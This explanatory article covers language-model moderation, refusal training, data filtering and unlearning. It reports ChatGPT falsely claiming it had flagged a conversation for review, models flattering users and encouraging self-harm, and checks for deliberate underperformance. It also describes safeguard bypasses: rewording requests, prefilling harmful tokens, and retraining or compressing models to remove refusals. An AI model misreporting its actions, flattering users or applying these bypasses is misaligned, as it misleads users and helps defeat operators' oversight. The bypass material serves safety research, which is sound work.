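# Moderation and human review of deployed language models, and their limits

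## Where moderation sits in a deployed language model

Moderation of a language model is the detection, review and enforcement that the company running the service, called the operator, carries out once the model is live. Users see little of this work. The operator may be the laboratory that made the model, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT and Anthropic is for Claude, or a business that has built a product on another company's model.

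A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pre-training, when its developer runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In a second stage, post-training, people rate or compare the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. This is called training on human feedback, and some of the replies come from real use. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, partly to make it less sycophantic.

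Models learn to refuse requests largely during post-training. If refusing a request for bomb-making instructions earns a better score than complying, the model learns to refuse such requests. Refusal training and the filtering of training data are both part of training-time safety, which covers everything a developer does to the model itself before release. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists the stages as pre-training, post-training, evaluation before release, and monitoring and action after release. Moderation takes place in the last stage.

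### The path of one message

Suppose a ChatGPT user spends an evening complaining about a former manager, then asks how to find out when the man leaves his office and what it would take to hurt him. The steps below follow what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their systems.

The model responds first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while allowing neutral questions about violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. The model would probably refuse here. It might well have helped if the user had asked only about the manager's working hours, without first complaining that evening.

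Whatever the model does, other programs check the user's prompts, the model's replies and any uploaded files, as OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains. Some are classifiers, which score how likely a message or conversation is to fall into a category such as threats. Others compare text against blocklists, or compare a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images.

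Some of these checks take effect during the conversation, including the classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If a classifier detects a probable attempt to make spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic can stop the reply altogether. In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and it may prevent the user from sharing the chat.

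A check can also set a flag, a mark that the conversation may need attention. The chatbot has no part in this, though it may claim otherwise. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for weeks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realized what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation and marked it for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can neither trigger a review nor see whether an automatic flag exists. The moderation system is separate software, and a user cannot contact it through the model.

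If the message about the manager raises a flag, a human reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behavior, so the evening of complaints now matters a good deal. OpenAI says this review is needed because automated systems may pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent. The reviewer may find that the user has broken the rules or might carry out an attack, pass the case on for closer examination, or dismiss it as low risk.

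OpenAI aims to revoke a user's access immediately if a violation is serious enough. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. The user can appeal. The company notifies the police if the conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to someone else.

The case may then change the model, classifiers or rules that a later user with a similar grievance encounters. Anthropic says that when it detects harmful outputs, its staff can rewrite a deployed model's system prompt or, for a more lasting correction, update the reward models, which score replies during training. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company also regularly revises its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models.

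### Neighboring activities

Training-time safety changes the model, while moderation acts on how people use it and does not change the weights unless someone feeds the results back into training. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve strangers reading private chats. The contractors Cox described judge whether a reply was good. They do not see usernames, so they cannot warn or ban anyone. A moderation reviewer judges whether someone has broken a rule and what the operator should do about it.

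Moderation of social networks came first, and chatbot operators have borrowed many of its tools, including blocklists and image fingerprints. But a social network moderates what its users write for one another, and those readers can complain. A conversation with a chatbot usually has no other reader, so operators would learn little from complaints and have to rely mostly on automated scanning. The operator's own product also writes half of the text. In the Brooks transcripts, Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the messages ChatGPT had written. Unlike a social network, the operator can stop a harmful reply at its source, but it also has to moderate its own product. OpenAI does moderate much as a social network would in the public spaces it runs, such as its forums and a feed of users' published creations. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the removal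 of forum posts and limits on the visibility of customized chatbots among its sanctions.

Supervising an AI's work is separate from moderation and falls to the user. OpenAI sells personal agents named dots, which can act and make purchases for a person. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require the user to set suitable limits for such an agent, review its actions and communications, and take responsibility for what it does. The user checks that the work is right, while the operator checks that the use is allowed. An agent can pass one check and fail the other, for example by ruining a set of accounts without breaking any usage rule, or by helping with a fraud exactly as its user wanted.

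### What moderation adds to training

A model normally produces its reply from one conversation. Even a chatbot that remembers one user's past chats has no access to other users' chats, but an operator can look across all of them. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for signs of trouble at the account level. Anthropic says, for example, that automated influence operations, which are campaigns to sway opinion through masses of inauthentic posts, may look like violations only in aggregate. One short political comment is unremarkable, and a model that refused to write it would refuse many honest people. The company also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compares its own records with outside reports of abuse.

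Moderation is also faster to change than a model's trained behavior. Retraining requires a developer to assemble data, train, test and release again, which commonly takes weeks or more. Some of Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models working from a written prompt, and an operator with this kind of classifier can rewrite the prompt and have a new rule in force within hours. Other fixes need no classifier. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with an outside institute to test when Claude might give out-of-date voting information and, without changing the model, added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source.

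This speed depends on somebody having already decided what the rule is. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

An operator can also remove a user, which a model cannot do. A refusal does little to stop a determined user, who can reword the request and try again. Removal can at least make the user start over with a new account.

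All this moderation enforces the operator's own rules about conduct. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from November 20, forbid threats, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, which nearly everyone would call wrong. They also forbid real-money gambling, unsolicited safety testing and the use of ChatGPT's output to train a substitute for OpenAI's models. Gambling is legal in many places, and unsolicited safety testing may be public-spirited. The ban on training substitutes partly concerns competition, although OpenAI gives the safety reason that capabilities can pass to the new model without the safeguards. Some prohibited uses are allowed with OpenAI's approval, for example by a police force or an intelligence agency. A person can also use a chatbot to write a cold and hurtful letter to an aging parent without breaking any of the rules. OpenAI itself calls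 its rules "no substitute" for legal requirements, professional duties or ethical obligations.

Moderation is an ethical control in roughly the way that a library's code of conduct is one. It can prevent harm, sometimes grave harm, by restraining people, but it does not give the model better values. Banning a user leaves the weights unchanged, so the next person to send the same request will be dealing with the same model. Moderation affects the model's own dispositions only when its results are fed back into training.

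### Origins in controlled access

An operator can withdraw access to a model only if the model stays on its own servers, and OpenAI chose that arrangement partly for this reason. In June 2020 it opened a private beta of its API (OpenAI, 2020). Other companies' software could use the API to send text to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest family of models, and receive a continuation. OpenAI had worried about disinformation with the earlier GPT-2, because such misuse is hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. It argued that an API was safer than an open release because the company could adjust access if harmful uses emerged.

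In those days, OpenAI exercised most of its control before an application went live. Every application first had to go through a production review, in which OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky the product was, who would use it and how the developer planned to address misuse. The company also cut off applications whose guardrails were too weak to limit misuse by their users.

OpenAI had prepared chiefly for influence operations, and it had capped the length of generated texts because earlier campaigns had relied on long misleading articles. In March 2022, after two years of moderation, it reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. The cap had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts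 amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. Existing academic tests were also of little help because they often did not reflect the risks OpenAI met in practice. The company built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and then reused them to filter the training data for later models.

The figure of "hundreds" comes from OpenAI and counts only the people it caught. OpenAI does not give the total number of users, and it ends the post by asking what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. The figure is decent evidence that the forecast was wrong about which abuses would be common, but it cannot show how common they were.

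OpenAI was nonetheless confident enough in its detection to end the waitlist for the API. In November 2022, three weeks before the launch of ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied instead on a mix of automated and manual monitoring of API use, according to the changelog of its usage policies.

### Laboratories and the businesses that build on them

When a laboratory no longer reviews each application in advance, much depends on what it expects of the businesses that offer them. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement with business customers, the customer is responsible for everything its end users do through its product, and solely responsible for judging whether the model's output suits the purpose. If an end user breaks the terms, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person, and may do so itself if the customer doesn't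 act promptly. It can also suspend the customer. OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its services unless the customer agrees, so by default it can't train its models on moderation cases from business traffic.

The everyday work of moderation therefore falls partly on companies that may never have done any. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises them to run a free moderation tool, have users register and log in, and keep a complaints channel that a person monitors. OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, safety identifiers, which are scrambled codes that stand for individual users. Without them, OpenAI may see only requests from one business, and a single abuser can put the whole account at risk. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* similarly suggests warning, slowing down or suspending repeat offenders and, at the most thorough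 level, setting up an internal team to review flagged prompts. These steps are also optional, although a business that fails to keep its users within Anthropic's rules may lose access to Claude.

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended the Singapore toy company FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and researchers at the consumer group PIRG had found that it would explain how to find and light matches and would talk at length about sex. FoloToy halted sales of all its products for a safety audit, the news site Futurism reported. OpenAI was able to cut off a business customer, but it acted after an outside group had published its tests. The suspension also appears not to have lasted. Before the end of the month, FoloToy was selling the bear again, and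 Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models customers could choose for it.

PIRG later tried signing up as a developer. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models. OpenAI had asked every applicant that question in 2020.

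## The difference between refusing a request and being unable to fulfil it

Two language models could answer every safety test identically, and both could politely decline to explain how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. One might decline because it never learned the virology, while the other learned it in pre-training and its developer then trained it to decline such questions. An operator who has only the test transcripts can't tell which model is which.

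Asking a virology question isn't enough to distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that lacks the knowledge. A tester could reword the question until it no longer looks dangerous, train the model a little further, or remove the refusals altogether. Sooner or later, the model that had been refusing would produce correct virology, while the other would keep giving vague or wrong answers unless the tester supplied the missing knowledge.

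An operator's moderation has to catch more when a model can answer a harmful request but refuses than when it is unable to answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaking a model that is unable to answer would yield very little on the subject. If the model is able to answer, any request that gets past the refusal leaves only the operator's classifiers, reviewers and bans to limit the damage.

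### Refusal and capability

A refusal is a behavior that depends on how the model interprets the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering specification, and even recommended components. When the request opened with a blunt demand to be told how, o3 replied that it couldn't help, although it had the same knowledge of pyrotechnics both times.

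Capability is what a model can do when it isn't refusing. Testers estimate it by elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance with good prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. The result is a minimum estimate, because someone may later find a better method.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organizations. The same request can therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos, and a test of Fable alone would underestimate what the weights can do.

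Laboratories measure dangerous capabilities on versions of a model trained not to refuse, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If the finished model declines every question in a weapons test, its score of zero shows only that it refuses those questions as worded. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions, which its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes as models without safeguards or other harmlessness training (Anthropic, 2026). The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation when it ran a simulated influence campaign. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

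A helpful-only version of a model can still score too low if it refuses or deliberately underperforms. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic looked for both by having another Claude model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests.

### How deep refusal training goes

If a model learns to refuse requests it could still fulfil, it matters how much of its output the training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mainly changed the first few words of an answer. They tested small models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families on 330 harmful instructions. The refusal-trained Llama model began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no refusal training, gave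 harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot," that share dropped to 2.1%, which made it look almost as safe as the trained model.

A little probability explains how training can stop there. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The chance that the model gives this answer is

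P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

The probability that a model gives a full harmful answer is the chance that it begins the answer multiplied by the chance that it carries on once it has begun. Training can push this product toward zero by reducing only the first chance, while the second can stay close to 1. Qi and colleagues checked this by comparing the predictions of models with and without this training at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed a great deal for the first few tokens and much less after that.

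As a result, a refusal-trained model is vulnerable to anything that changes how its answer begins. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and given the first 40, it did so in 57.0%. Further training also undid the refusals quickly. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

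The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with an apology rarely produces a harmful continuation, so it is rarely penalized for one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also explains the problem mathematically. Once an answer is under way, the model predicts each next token with near certainty, and training barely changes such predictions, so the updates are concentrated at the beginning of the answer.

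Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Afterwards, when the model was given five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, it responded harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Its general usefulness declined only slightly. Deliberate retraining on harmful data could still make it give harmful answers.

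Later models had the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 supplied tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time. A Gemma model trained to recover, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, refused in only about half of cases after 500 tokens, so the deeper training had mostly delayed the failure.

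Zhang and colleagues' own remedy does not change the model's weights. At intervals during an answer, their software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, which prompts the model to reassess the exchange. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even 500 tokens into a harmful answer. In another version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity at the marker. It caught nearly all harmful continuations up to 2,500 tokens long and rarely stopped harmless ones. The models' internal states apparently indicate that an answer is harmful even while the models continue writing it. An operator can run such a check on its own servers, but anyone running a downloaded copy of a model can leave it out.

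Newer training methods affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages of increasing difficulty suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports changes that last through the model's reasoning and final answer on safety-related requests, with little effect on ordinary ones. However, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes shallow training as the known state of current models. Its design has the model assess a request before committing to an answer.

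Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but this does not guarantee that they will refuse a harmful request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identified a harmful prompt and leaned toward refusing for most of their reasoning, but that this tendency dropped sharply just before the answer began.

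### Safe completions

A model trained to either comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends, which is hard when a request is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful applications. To address this, Yuan and colleagues trained models to focus on whether the answer itself would be safe. OpenAI introduced this approach, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. In the second, it writes its own replies and receives a reward

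r = h × s,

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a cautious overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give the overview. OpenAI changed its rules to suit, and now asks whether an answer would meaningfully facilitate harm. A question about car thieves' tactics, for example, can get a broad description of well-known methods. If the user announces a harmful purpose, the model should still refuse, so intent hasn't dropped out entirely.

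The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 was newer and more capable in many respects, so the training method can't explain all of the improvement. A cleaner comparison used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, and it showed a clearer gain in helpfulness than in safety. On the biological prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal model and more helpful by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. In a separate evaluation, outside reviewers judged pairs of answers to requests about illicit behavior.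 They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal model's in 30%.

Safe completions also have drawbacks. The smaller model did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe. Someone has to decide where useful background ends and operational detail begins, and a partial answer gives a malicious user more information than a flat refusal. The method also doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge. The outside reviewers still considered about one in ten of GPT-5's answers unsafe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

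### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Filtering the training data comes closest to producing the first model in the thought experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that could help with a biological attack, and tested this with questions on related but harmless material.

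The filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. Any document with at least two of them went to a classifier, which judged whether it really contained the dangerous kind of content. More than 90% of documents never needed the second check, and the whole process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

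The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on the biological questions and about as well on everything else tested. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. Even so, each attempt took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The team expects good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The research dataset and tests the team borrowed cost over $200,000 to make.

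Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. In an open-book test, each of 1,000 questions came with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A chatbot that can search the web might find such passages. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search, which limits how much the model adds.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect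 grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, despite an earlier worry that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it.

The main drawback of filtering is that it removes legitimate knowledge along with the dangerous kind. A model that can't discuss how viruses spread is less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an operator could keep the removed material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Mistakes are also slow to correct, because a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run and may then have to start again.

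Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that technical facts are precise and come from relatively few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness, or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, almost anywhere. Filtering is especially awkward for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. It has not always worked in biology either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that one implementation was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

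Developers may filter training data without targeting individual harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. A developer adjusts the finished weights so that the model performs badly on a chosen subject but as well as before on everything else. This costs far less than training a new model and can be done after a problem is discovered. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Unlike filtering, it remained effective in the open-book test, and combining the two gave the best protection overall. Every combination failed against an attacker who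 both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Most unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the weakness to parts of the model that learn to suppress the knowledge while leaving it in place. A developer who uses unlearning to make a model unable to fulfil a request therefore usually gets another model that refuses but still has the knowledge.

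Such a model can regain the knowledge without being attacked. Developers routinely compress models by storing each weight less precisely, to run them on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail under a common form of this compression. Ordinary retraining can have the same effect. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models further on harmless encyclopedia text, the protection soon wore off, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

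Unlearning can also do damage that the usual tests miss. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a standard benchmark checks for lost knowledge mostly with questions on subjects far from the one being unlearned. A model may have lost much of its knowledge of ordinary microbiology and still score well because its knowledge of history and law is intact.

Two newer approaches act during pre-training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers unwanted knowledge into one part of the model, which the developer can then remove. So far the evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects such as Spanish. Like filtering, the method is probably vulnerable to information supplied with the question. *DETER* (2026) uses the dangerous data to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

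### Failures without a jailbreak

A model can also fail to refuse when nobody is trying to get around its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

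OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism. One plausible explanation is that a model's reply depends on the whole conversation, so a long, intimate exchange gives it a lot of text, including its own earlier replies, to continue in the same spirit. The user in OpenAI's example may be in distress and not be trying to get around any safeguards. External safeguards can fail too. In the same post, OpenAI said it had failed to block some content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

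OpenAI has since updated GPT-5, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the new version was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes for risks that emerge over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide or self-harm. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and a relative improvement doesn't show how often the model still fails. The results suggest that training can reduce the weakness, but that it was still worth working on nine months after OpenAI acknowledged it.

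Answers that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, like the short political comments of an influence operation. A fraudster might ask for a polite business letter, then a translation, then a table of names and payment dates. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes real cases, including a crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to streamline its work. A Russian influence operation reportedly had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video generators, so the finished propaganda never appeared in ChatGPT.

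None of the three methods above does much about this. Safe-completion training scores a prompt and the final answer to it, without considering the user's earlier conversations. Filtering and unlearning remove specialized knowledge, but these users need only ordinary writing, so even the first model in the thought experiment would help them. The operator can still look across many conversations, and OpenAI says it does this to find patterns of behavior instead of judging isolated exchanges.

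### When the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives up the control that OpenAI kept by running GPT-3 on its own servers. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer receives no messages to scan and has no account to close. A business that offers the model to others can moderate its own customers, but the developer can't make everyone with a copy do the same.

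Safeguards shipped with a model's weights are optional in practice. Casper and colleagues note that users can easily switch off external filters, and that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working.

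The difference between refusing and being unable matters much more for a released model than for a hosted one. Anyone with a released model can remove its refusals by retraining it, which Qi and colleagues did in six updates. A lack of knowledge lasts longer, but Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make that retraining sufficiently laborious.

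### Whether a capable model should be released

If a capable model's safeguards can fail, one might conclude that nobody should release it. The argument has five premises:

1. The model can substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.
2. Its safeguards will sometimes fail.
3. Some of the people who get past them will want to cause a catastrophe and will act on the help.
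4. They couldn't get comparable help elsewhere.
5. The expected harm is greater than the benefit of release.

Developers largely grant the first premise for some current models. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and has released it broadly. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right access, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems largely on its own.

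Few people would dispute the second premise. The third is the hardest to check, because a developer can't survey would-be mass murderers. Much therefore rests on the last two, and a rough formula shows how the parts fit together:

added harm = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

N is the number of people who seriously try, b the share who get past the safeguards, p₁ their chance of success with the model's help, p₀ their chance without it, and H the size of the harm. Fallible safeguards mean only that b is above zero, which doesn't settle whether to release the model. But if the harm is a pandemic, even a very small b may be too high.

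One reply is that attacks take effort, which keeps b low. Getting past a hosted model's safeguards may take skill and many attempts, and developers now measure this effort before release. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The reply works well for impulsive and unskilled attackers, but less well if one skilled person publishes a method, since others can then use it with almost no effort. Rathi and Radford consider even the classifiers around hosted models vulnerable to jailbreaks that take little effort to find. With open weights, a single person can do the retraining and share the result.

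Detection can limit harm when a model is able to do what it refuses to do. A hosted model's operator can notice repeated attempts and remove the user before one succeeds, or interrupt a project that needs weeks of help. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and the publication of Gizmodo's article, though that figure includes only the ones it found. Detection can also expose faults in the model. OpenAI describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, whose unwanted behavior the company's tests had missed. Because only a limited group was using it under monitoring, staff could pause access, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access. Detection fails completely for a model with public weights. For a hosted model, it is strong against a fraud that takes months, but weak when one answer supplies the missing step and the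 user never comes back.

The last reply is that the model adds little to what people can already find, so p₁ is hardly larger than p₀. A developer can test this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. This is the right comparison, but the groups were small, and writing a plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

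This reply was more convincing when models were weaker. Anthropic now judges that its model could meaningfully help with a known weapon, which means it judges p₁ to be noticeably above p₀. A company can still point to its competitors' models as part of what is already available. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by only 6 to 12 months, so withholding a model may delay access for only a limited time. However, this comparison is flawed because if every company measures its new model against the last one somebody else released, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing.

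Companies have looked for options between full release and none. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and OpenAI began the release of its GPT-5.6 models with a limited preview at the US government's request. *Behold Mythos!* describes a different arrangement for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. When classifiers flag a request in a risky field, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing, so the user still gets a reply, but from a less capable model.

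## How automated systems choose which conversations to flag

When Claude Fable 5 passes a biology question to a weaker model, a classifier has triggered the switch. The operator sets in advance the minimum classifier score that will raise a flag or cause a switch. How often the flags are right depends on the classifier's quality and, to a surprising degree, on how rare the harm is.

### Building a classifier

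*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The team first defined what the classifier should detect, dividing some of its five main categories by severity. Within hateful content, for example, a call to kill members of a group counted separately from an insulting stereotype about them. The definitions also excluded acceptable content, such as sex education material or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it.

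People then labelled examples according to these definitions. When the instructions were vague, labellers used their own judgment, and their inconsistent labels made the classifier less reliable. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. To audit the labels, it checked ten examples in each category that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had rated as probably undesired. Random samples had been of little use because nearly all traffic is harmless, and a labeller who marked everything harmless would agree with the auditor almost every time.

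The team built the classifier by adding eight outputs to a small pre-trained GPT model, one for each main category and one for each of three of the most severe subcategories. They then trained the model to produce scores that matched the labels.

Finding enough harmful examples was difficult. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a labeller reading at random would have to read about 2,500 prompts to find each one. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The team selected some messages from a large batch of real traffic at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled these messages, the team retrained the classifier, and the process repeated. In an experiment, about 40% of the messages chosen this way contained something undesired,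 compared with 3.4% of messages chosen at random. The random portion is still necessary because selecting by score misses any kind of harm that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

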